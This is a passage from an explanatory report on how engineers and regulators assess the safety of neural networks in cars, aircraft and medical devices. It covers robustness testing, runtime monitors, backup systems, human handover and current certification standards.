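For handwritten digits, Dong and colleagues used balls that allow changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When Tramèr and colleagues deliberately altered digits within the same limit, people read more than a fifth of them as a different digit. The assumption that every image inside such a ball has the same label is therefore false for digits, and an engineer can't use it to defend the cell size. The effect on the estimate may still be small, since random noise will almost never turn a 3 into a 5.

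The space of possible photographs also has far too many cells to test. Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 to 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test balls around a random sample from a collection of real images. This makes the calculation possible but leaves out plausible images unlike any in the collection.

The operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use, is another weak point. Training data may not reflect it, because engineers often collect equal numbers of each class even if one is much rarer in use. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or updating the profile during operation, which doesn't require labels.

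They also tested the method on a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and barrels, and on a small wheeled robot that reads five kinds of sign. Adversarial training made the underwater robot's network more reliable by their measure. For the wheeled robot, it reduced a standard sign-detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that a loss this large could outweigh the gain in robustness.

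### Counting adversarial examples instead of finding one

The error rate within a cell is closely related to what researchers call probabilistic robustness. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as the chance that a network keeps its label after a random change to the input. If x′ is a random input within a distance γ of x, it is the probability that

N(x′) = N(x).

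A proof of robustness fails if the norm ball contains even one adversarial example, while probabilistic robustness depends on how much of the ball such examples fill. In the linear classifier described earlier, the worst tiny change shifted the score by 5.9, while a random one shifted it by only about 0.015. An image with a score of 1 therefore has an adversarial example nearby, but random noise would almost never produce one.

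Zhao argues that the probabilistic measure is more useful where nobody is attacking the system, because engineers need the risk to be acceptably low, not zero. This is reasonable for camera noise, but the measure offers no protection against an attacker, who will look for the worst change rather than a random one. The result also depends on which random changes the engineer chooses, and most studies use pixel noise, which is a poor model of rain. Since the definition compares the network's answer with the one it gave for the unchanged input, a network that repeats the same wrong answer still counts as robust.

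Simple sampling is slow when failures are rare. Researchers can speed it up by generating random versions of an image and keeping the 10% that come closest to changing the label. They then make random variations of those and repeat the selection until the label changes. If that takes six rounds, the probability that a random version changes the label is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and a few thousand samples may be enough to estimate it.

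Zhao points out that the field has no standard benchmark for these estimates and no rigorous way to turn them into claims about the safety of a whole system.

### Why neuron coverage is a poor guide

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never executes. Researchers adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of a network's hidden units that at least one test input activates.

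In the small traffic-light network from the previous section, for example, the input (0.6, 0.4) activates both hidden units, so a single test achieves 100% coverage while checking one point on the plane. Measures that track finer ranges of activity are harder to satisfy, but Bensalem and colleagues note that even these may be unrelated to the property the tester cares about, because hidden units, unlike program variables, usually have no clear meaning.

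Coverage could still help engineers find varied faults to correct. Dong and colleagues distinguish this from estimating how often a system fails, which requires test inputs in the proportions that the system will meet in use. Tests chosen to activate unusual units therefore don't give a failure rate, however many faults they find.

### When the labels are wrong more often than the network

All these estimates count disagreements with labels that stand in for the human oracle. Suppose a tester has 30,000 images and 1% of the labels are wrong. A perfect network would disagree with about 300 labels. With two classes, a network that errs on 1 image in 10,000 would disagree with about 303, if its errors are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. These totals typically vary by about 17 by chance, so the tester can't tell the two networks apart. Neither network would come close to zero recorded failures.

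Experts could affordably check the 300 or so disagreements, but this would miss every image on which the network and the label are wrong in the same way. Such errors are likely if the same annotators, following the same instructions, also labelled the training data. If the network repeats one in 20 of the labelling mistakes, it makes undetected errors on 1 in 2,000 images, five times the target rate.

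To rule this out, the experts would also have to check about 30,000 images on which the network and the label agree, and find no errors. They would have to be more reliable than the network, too. If each of three experts errs independently on 1% of images, their majority is wrong on about 3 in 10,000. With five such experts, the majority would be wrong on well under 1 in 10,000, but only if the experts don't tend to misjudge the same images.

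Another problem with operating experience is that a system's own actions can hide the right answer. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts simulate what would have happened without the system's action, and acknowledge that their own calculations leave out any uncertainty about the labels these simulations produce.

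### Whose operating domain?

Engineers usually describe where a self-driving car may operate in terms such as road type, weather and time of day. They use this description, called the operational design domain, to decide what data to collect and what to test. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that a network receives arrays of numbers, and that the differences that affect its output may not match any of these categories. In their example, a network labelled a mural on a building as a bus. An ordinary list of driving conditions wouldn't include murals, and people wouldn't find the scene difficult.

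They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and discarded the record of her path each time. People would regard a person with a bicycle as a normal part of a street scene.

This mismatch doesn't affect the zero-failure bound if the tests are a random sample of what the car will meet, since murals would appear as often in the tests as on the road. It matters when engineers use human categories to reduce the amount of testing. The 29 foggy scenes in the earlier example are enough only if they are a fair sample of fog. If the network fails mainly when fog surrounds a low sun, and the simulator never produces that combination, the result is far too optimistic. Engineers take the same risk when they apply test results from one city to another because both have "urban roads,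 daylight, dry weather".

Ryan and McDermid therefore propose studying each network to find out which inputs it handles well, and then describing its limits in terms that safety engineers can use. They are unsure how feasible this is. Retraining may also change those limits, so engineers would have to check them again each time.

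## Can the rest of the system make up for a network's errors?

Engineers who can't show that a network's errors are rare enough can instead add components to try to catch those errors before they cause harm. For example, a radar can make a car brake when the network misses a pedestrian.

These components also have to let the car drive. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a controller that is guaranteed to be safe when given the lane's exact position. That guarantee no longer holds once a network estimates the position and misreads the lane in fog. Braking and staying put would restore safety, so in the study, any correction must also interfere with normal driving as little as possible.

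### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them or trigger a fallback. Many look for inputs unlike the training data, because networks tend to do worse on these.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested the best that such a monitor could do in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones and simulated a detector that always told the two apart. In the easiest tests, the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the network's list of classes, so the network always got them wrong. Even then, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also got some ordinary images wrong. That share would rise if the mix contained fewer unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images were ordinary ones that had been blurred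 or brightened, the detector also rejected many correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) judges monitors this way for a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. One monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within set limits. Another checks the image's brightness and three similar properties against the training images. A third compares the network's internal activity with its activity during correct detections. The table gives percentages of all 2,212 test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

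| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they also reject so many correct answers that an accepted answer is nearly as likely to be wrong as before. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate at 20.2%. Dario and colleagues used a strict definition of an error, which partly explains the high rates, but they say the monitors reject too much for use in a safety-critical system.

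*Monitizer* (2024) warns that a monitor can work well on one kind of unfamiliar input and badly on another. The check on image properties had this problem. With light random noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. With one type of moderate blur, the network erred on 38.6% of images, and the check missed more than four-fifths of those errors.

### Good boxes and bad boxes

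Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that learns from the network's mistakes as well as its successes:

1. Engineers record the network's internal activity for many past inputs, along with each label and whether it was right.
2. They group similar records and enclose each group in a box, which is a range of values for each recorded number.
3. They mark a box good if it represents correct decisions and bad if it represents wrong ones.
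4. During operation, the monitor accepts a decision whose activity falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, and a good box covers 2 to 3 for the first and 5 to 7 for the second. The monitor then accepts a new input with activity (2.4, 6.1).

Bensalem and colleagues want to attach two statistical bounds to this. The first applies to each box b and has the form

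P(error in b ≤ ε_b) > 1 − δ_b,

so an engineer can be confident, to a chosen degree, that the error rate inside the box is at most ε_b. One tool they suggest is Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. If 1,000 fresh inputs land in a box without an error, it gives

ε_b = √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 3.9%

at 95% confidence. The zero-failure formula from the previous section gives 0.3% for the same data, so it is the better choice here. The inputs have to be fresh because a box drawn around correct decisions can't reveal errors among those same decisions.

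The second bound concerns how reliably the monitor can tell whether a future input belongs in one of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work, so they haven't proved a limit on the error rate of the network and monitor together, which is the number a safety engineer needs.

If each of 100 boxes has a bound with 95% confidence, about five of the bounds could be wrong. An engineer could demand 99.95% confidence in each box, which is enough for 95% confidence that all the bounds hold. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 in every box would then take about 76,000 fresh inputs per box, or 7.6 million in total.

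### Sampling the neighbours

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor for aerospace that judges one output at a time. It makes 1,000 copies of the input with small random changes, runs the network on each and counts how many get the original label. An adversarial example often lies in a small region of inputs that the network mislabels, so many of the altered copies should get a different label. If the count is above a threshold, the system uses the output. Otherwise it sends the case to a human expert.

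The right threshold and alteration size vary by class. Katz and colleagues chose both by trying many combinations on images known to be genuine or adversarial, giving more weight to catching adversarial images than to accepting genuine ones.

Katz and colleagues tested DEM on CIFAR-10 with two networks. Depending on the class and network, it flagged 86% to 99% of adversarial images and accepted 50% to 99% of genuine ones. The leading rival method flagged only 30% to 57% of adversarial images but accepted 74% to 92% of genuine ones. With one network, DEM scored 99% on both measures for frogs but accepted only 51% of genuine cat images. Katz and colleagues say that the results as a whole don't meet aerospace standards.

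The test also left out the most common kind of error, because the researchers first removed every image that the network misclassified without any attack. These images made up about 12% of the test set for one network and 16% for the other, and DEM may well accept many of them. In the one-number traffic light example, the network wrongly labels 0.56 "stop" and gives the same label to every input within 0.01, so checking nearby inputs would not reveal the mistake.

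### The monitor has a boundary too

The main objection to monitors is that separating acceptable inputs from unacceptable ones is another classification problem. Guérin and colleagues define the perfect monitor as one that rejects an input exactly when the network's label differs from the correct one. With two classes, reversing the network's label on every rejected input would produce a perfect classifier. A perfect monitor is therefore as hard to build as a perfect network, and a real one has its own decision boundary, which can differ from human judgement in the same ways.

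The usual reply is that a monitor can err on the side of rejection, because rejecting a correct answer makes the system less available, while accepting a wrong one may kill someone. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects everything makes the network safe but useless.

This reply works only if something safe happens after a rejection. A pilot who can see the runway can land without the network, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard. Rejecting more often also helps little if the monitor can't distinguish errors from correct answers. The three runway monitors rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate among the rest was still 17.7%.

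### Looking up the known mistakes

The objection does not apply if engineers can list every mistake in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that gives pilots advice on turning and one on climbing or descending. The correct advice for each situation already exists in a table, but the table for the real system needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte. Small networks can store nearly the same information in much less space.

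The researchers trained the networks on every entry in the simplified tables, then ran them on every entry again. Wherever a network gave a wrong answer, they saved the correct one in a small lookup table called the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
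| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Networks' answers correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of safety net | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

The combined system matches the original table in every listed situation, however bad the network is. A worse network only means that the safety net must hold more corrections. The climbing system needs about 800,000 corrections, which take up over 99% of its memory, but both systems would still fit on the flight computer.

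However, the guarantee covers only the listed situations. The table for turning has 41 values for each angle, an average of 9 degrees apart, and the system rounds a real encounter to the nearest listed one, whereas the original tables interpolate between entries. An earlier version of the safety net came with a stronger guarantee, a proof of agreement over continuous ranges. The models are also much simpler than the real systems. The turning model assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. It has 53,792 situations, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full version would have about 1.2 billion.

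Engineers can't use this method for camera images, because nobody has a table of the right labels for every possible picture.

### A simpler system that can take over

In a design called Simplex, a simple controller that engineers can verify runs alongside a complex one that they can't, and takes over near an unsafe state. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply this to a car's perception. Next to the driving network they run a conventional program that looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

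y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program.

Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program then detects any obstacle 0.7 metres tall from 50 metres away. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs v²/12 metres to stop from v metres per second. Before any allowance for delays, the maximum speed from which it can stop in time is therefore √(12 × 50) ≈ 24.5 metres per second, or 88 kilometres an hour. For an obstacle 0.4 metres tall, the maximum falls to 56 kilometres an hour.

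This avoids much of the trouble with human judgement, because the program only has to detect that something is in the way, not label it. But it can't read a traffic light, and an earlier version of the design braked to a full stop for obstacles anywhere in view. Bansal and colleagues reduce this needless braking in two ways. The program first sends the obstacle's position to the car's planner, which can look for a safe way round, and overrides the planner only if the new plan is also unsafe. It also uses the network's estimate of the lane lines, so that the car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, slows down for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

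Safety engineers normally do not let a trusted component rely on an untrusted one. Bansal and colleagues prove that in this case the car is still protected against missed obstacles as long as the lane estimate is right. If both outputs are wrong, the car is less safe than with the earlier design. For example, if each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to any component that depends on it, the chance of an unsafe action is 75% with the network alone, 62.5% with the new design and 50% with the earlier one.

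They call lane detection and obstacle detection independent because neither output feeds into the other. But in their test system both come from one network that processes the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a software fault could easily make both fail at once. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

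### One failure in a million?

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of a network and its backup to find how often both fail, but only if the two fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the other, both fail once in a million. If the backup fails on 10% of the demands where the network fails, both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

To show with 95% confidence that the second channel shares at most 1% of the first one's failures, engineers need to observe about 300 failures of the first channel and no shared ones, which takes about 300,000 demands. They would need the same number to show directly that the pair fails less than once in 100,000 demands. Assuming that the channels fail independently therefore reduces the testing needed only if the engineers have some other reason to believe it.

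The evidence suggests that two networks trained on similar data cannot make up for each other's errors. In tests by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, CNNs of different designs trained on the same images made many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem in language models, and finds that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors. Two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no link between the models.

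Having several models vote doesn't fix a network's errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it.

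Checking whether models disagree also misses many errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors, and choosing models from different families barely helped. These probes err far more often than once in 1,000 demands, so the figure doesn't apply to a car, but it suggests that assuming 10% shared failures may be optimistic.

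Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to make up for a network's errors. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead in three ways and uses the median. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third measurement comes from a camera network with no guarantee. If the true distance is 40 metres and the three readings are 39.5, 40.6 and 90, the median is 40.6. Whenever two readings are within a metre of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the network's reading is.

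Engineers can therefore prove that the distance estimate is accurate behind a wide car in dry weather, and run all their tests in the other conditions. Vin and colleagues got a stronger guarantee this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. In snow, though, the laser and the camera may both be badly wrong, and then the median can be wrong even if the radar is right.

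### Handing over to a person

The last backup is often a person, who has to be paying attention. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, the test car had a safety driver whose job was to step in if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone. The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the driver looked up only about one second before it, in which time a car going 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres.

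A person's attention matters more here than their skill. Suppose a driver is attentive 80% of the time, and catches 99% of the network's errors when attentive and none when distracted. The driver then misses about 21% of the errors, so a network that fails once in 1,000 demands causes an uncorrected failure about once in 4,800 demands. A perfectly skilled driver who was distracted just as often would reduce the rate only to once in 5,000.

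Cautious monitors make it harder for the expert to stay attentive. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a monitor like DEM flags 90% of those but also 30% of genuine inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the expert receives 9 adversarial ones and about 3,000 false alarms, and will probably come to expect each new alarm to be false. If a monitor flags too little, a driver has nothing to do for hours and then must decide within seconds. Uncertainty examples, where the network is unsure about a scene that any driver finds easy, are hard to handle for the same reason.

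Remote workers don't have to watch one road for hours, but many cars may need them at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once a day, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. That is about eight hours of work, which one person could do in a shift if the requests were spread evenly. If a power cut makes all the cars need help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 50 people.

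## What do regulators and standards require today?

Even with proofs, test results and backup systems, an engineer usually needs an authority's permission before the public can use the product. In countries that don't require permission in advance, the manufacturer must be ready to defend the product afterwards. Most existing rules were designed for software that people write line by line, and they fit trained networks badly.

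### Requirements that end in data

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to break each requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to some code. A reviewer can then check that every requirement has been implemented and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Tests must also cover the code, and for the most critical software they must show that each condition in a decision affects the result. If an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, three tests are enough: low with wheels up, high with wheels up, and low with wheels down.

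In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why requirements tracing and code coverage don't work for neural networks. Nobody can identify the weights that implement a particular requirement, so the reviewer has nothing to trace. Full code coverage is also too easy to achieve, because a single input can execute all the code.

Most of the missing part of the requirement is in the training data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues argue in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that a specification for a trained system has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. If annotators label people pushing bicycles as cyclists, they in effect give the network a wrong requirement, which even a perfect review of its code would not reveal.

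### Learning assurance in European aviation

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls its answer to this problem learning assurance. The aim is to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. The main steps are:

1. Engineers state what the component has to do and define its operational design domain.
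2. They set quality requirements for the data, including the labels, and collect separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose performance measures, then design and train the network and record how they did it.
4. They test the trained network on independent data and look for evidence that it generalises and withstands small disturbances.
5. They convert it into the program that will run on the aircraft and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
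6. They test that program against the component's requirements, and then the whole system against its own.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W.

The guidance says more about what to show than about how much is enough. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that EASA wants evidence that data are representative but sets no numerical threshold. They suggest comparing the target distribution P of each input parameter with the distribution Q in the data:

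D = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

Suppose half of all encounters should involve an aircraft ahead and half an aircraft behind. If the data are split 60–40, D is about 0.02, which they would call excellent. If the split is 80–20, D is about 0.22, and they would recommend collecting more data. They stress that these ranges are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

EASA's guidance also mentions the chi-squared test, but Stefani and colleagues found it unsuitable for large datasets. With 10 million encounters, the test would reject a split of 50.1 to 49.9 as unrepresentative, although the difference hardly matters.

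Data can match the target on every parameter and still lack some combinations of them. If half the images show fog and half were taken at night, there may be none of fog at night. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the operating domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells to check how much data each contains. This soon becomes impossible, because 14 parameters with ten ranges each produce 100 trillion cells. Checking only pairs of parameters is much easier, since the 91 pairs have 100 combinations each, or 9,100 in total. But a network that fails only when three conditions coincide could pass such a check.

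### Which aircraft functions are eligible

Aviation engineers assign each component a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. In its 2024 guidance, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only in components at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. Engineers can't assign a network a lower level than the component that contains it, so adding a monitor inside the component doesn't reduce the evidence they need for the network.

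EASA separately classifies AI by how much authority it has:

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3 | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors it remotely or is not involved |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question fits the cases of inattentive drivers and overloaded remote workers in the previous section.

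These expectations are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first proposed AI specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for AI at levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

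On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA says the draft opens the way to operations where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It took comments until 12 August. Until binding rules exist, EASA can use its guidance to set special conditions for individual projects.

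A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to give manufacturers a common way to meet both sets of expectations. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but the web page of the EUROCAE group writing it, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only levels C and D because the group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

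### A virtual weight sensor for helicopters

An Airbus Helicopters project shows what this evidence can look like. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their weight, so operators add up cautious estimates for the airframe, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight during takeoff. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show when parts need replacing. The team assumed the function would be level C.

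The network receives 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. Nobody can write a formula that gives the aircraft's true weight from these 350 numbers, so the team wrote statistical requirements instead. R² is the share of the variation in true weight that the estimates account for.

| Measure on the test data | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
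| Average error, as a share of maximum takeoff weight | below 3% | 1.9% |
| R² | above 80% | 84.9% |
| Upper limit on average error, 99% confidence | below 3.15% | below 2% |
| Lower limit on R², 99% confidence | above 76% | above 82.8% |

The team found the confidence limits by drawing random samples from its test results 10,000 times and recalculating the two measures each time. A separate formula gave a minimum of 1,811 test samples, and the team had 2,110. The published inputs to that formula, a spread of 0.05 and an average error of 0.019, would give about 18,400, so the two inputs are probably on different scales. The resampling result is consistent with the smaller minimum of 1,811.

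A low average error can also include rare large errors. If one takeoff in 100 were wrong by 20% of the maximum weight, the average error would still be below 3% as long as the errors on the other takeoffs averaged 2.8% or less. The R² requirement limits large errors somewhat, because R² is calculated from squared errors, but neither requirement sets a maximum error for a single takeoff.

The remaining requirements concern the program on the aircraft. The team used interval arithmetic to prove that the network's intermediate values stay within the ranges its number formats can hold. This is much easier than proving that the weight is right. They also required the deployed program to give exactly the same output as the trained network. Eight of nine combinations of processor, number format and compiler settings did so on the test data. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds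 in one step, which changes the rounding.

Valot and colleagues store the trained weights in a file separate from the code. An engineer can then retrain the network without repeating the work on the code, as long as the new weights stay within set limits. The performance tests would presumably have to be repeated.

They call the result a good starting point for certification. Weight estimation is also an easier case than a camera network, because weight is a physical quantity and no annotator has to decide the right answer. Engineers use their judgement to choose the 3% limit and the conditions in which the estimate is valid.

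### One case at a time in American aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of general guidance. It keeps existing processes where they work and agrees on special evidence where they don't. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and its first approvals will be for learned AI.

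Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe an early case from that company. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a small network, in place of a slower conventional algorithm, to suggest an altitude to the pilot. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, its data and training process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how the company could show compliance, and recorded this in an approved document called an issue paper.

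The function is level D, and the pilot always decides whether to follow the suggestion. The network still had to meet the normal assurance requirements, even though it is only part of a larger program. The FAA agreed to a method of showing compliance for this case only, and did not approve neural networks in general or this network for other uses.

The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 focuses too much on how engineers develop a network and not enough on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the trained network, including its precision, expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity to small changes in its input. The concern seems reasonable, since D'Amour and colleagues showed that one training process can produce networks that behave differently on unfamiliar images. Engineers can't tell which of those networks they have from records of the process,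 even good ones.

A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

### Three standards for cars

Standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic part malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a camera image. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such a malfunction, including Ryan and McDermid's example of a network that labelled a mural as a bus, because the network was working as trained.

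Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that ISO 26262 did not address the peculiarities of machine learning. They said that ISO 21448 included the possibility that a system works as trained but not as intended, but lacked strict criteria for adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. It gives guidance on data, training, monitoring in use and building an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

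A manufacturer can use ISO standards to organise evidence, but ISO does not approve cars. A government decides whether to approve a car or, in some countries, the manufacturer itself does.

### A careful driver as the yardstick

In Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. It approves the system in the vehicle and does not approve the network separately.

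The regulation sets out which crashes the car should avoid, using a simple model of a competent and careful driver. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the other vehicle is 20 kilometres an hour slower, this driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a crash. The automated car should therefore avoid a crash when the gap is 12 metres, but a crash may be acceptable when it is 8.

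This driver model is a proxy for human judgement, like a norm ball, but it concerns what a driver does rather than how a driver labels an image. It is also much easier to check, because a tester can measure the gap and the braking without knowing what the network detected. However, the model covers only a few kinds of event and doesn't test whether the car would recognise a school bus.

In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation. The approval allowed the car to drive itself on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, with a driver ready to take over when asked. The UN later amended the regulation to allow speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which relies on the manufacturer's safety case, audits, tests and monitoring of vehicles in use.

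The United States has long relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover features such as brakes and lights, but they have not traditionally required tests of whether a car's software can recognise a pedestrian. Regulators therefore judge this software mainly after something has gone wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving.

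Individual states can also require their own permits. In August 2023, a California regulator allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October, the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Such permits depend on a company's continuing conduct as well as on the evidence it submitted.

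### Doctors as the comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for a stated use, so the evidence a company needs depends on which patients, cameras and users it says the device is for. Many AI devices enter the market after the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification instead.

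A company can compare its software's answers with a reference standard, such as a panel's diagnosis or a biopsy. If doctors will use the software as an aid, the company can also run a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same scans with and without it. Human judgement may supply both the reference standard and the baseline performance, so systematic errors shared by the experts can affect the result twice.

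In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a specialist whether to refer the patient. In the supporting study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the software would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 others unnecessarily.

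An error rate like that would be far too high for collision avoidance. It can be acceptable in screening because many people with diabetes don't get regular eye examinations, and an unnecessary referral just leads to another examination. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and it excluded patients with certain other eye problems.

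Retraining could make an authorised device behave differently, so the FDA lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, for which it published final guidance in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the company will test each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining for a new camera as long as the software still detects at least 87% of diseased eyes in a fixed test set. The new version could meet this threshold and still fail on patients whom the old one diagnosed correctly.

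### If review loosened in stages

An authority could also reduce human supervision as experience accumulates. Suppose it let an AI prescribe mild acne creams without a doctor's visit.

In such a scheme, physicians might approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it and review each of the next 400 afterwards. They would then check only a weekly sample.

These numbers are small for finding rare errors. If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the zero-failure formula gives only 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit is about 0.6%. This may be enough for mild acne creams, but not for drugs where getting one prescription in 200 wrong could kill someone. The calculation also assumes the reviewing physician's judgement is correct, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined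 to agree with it.

### The EU AI Act

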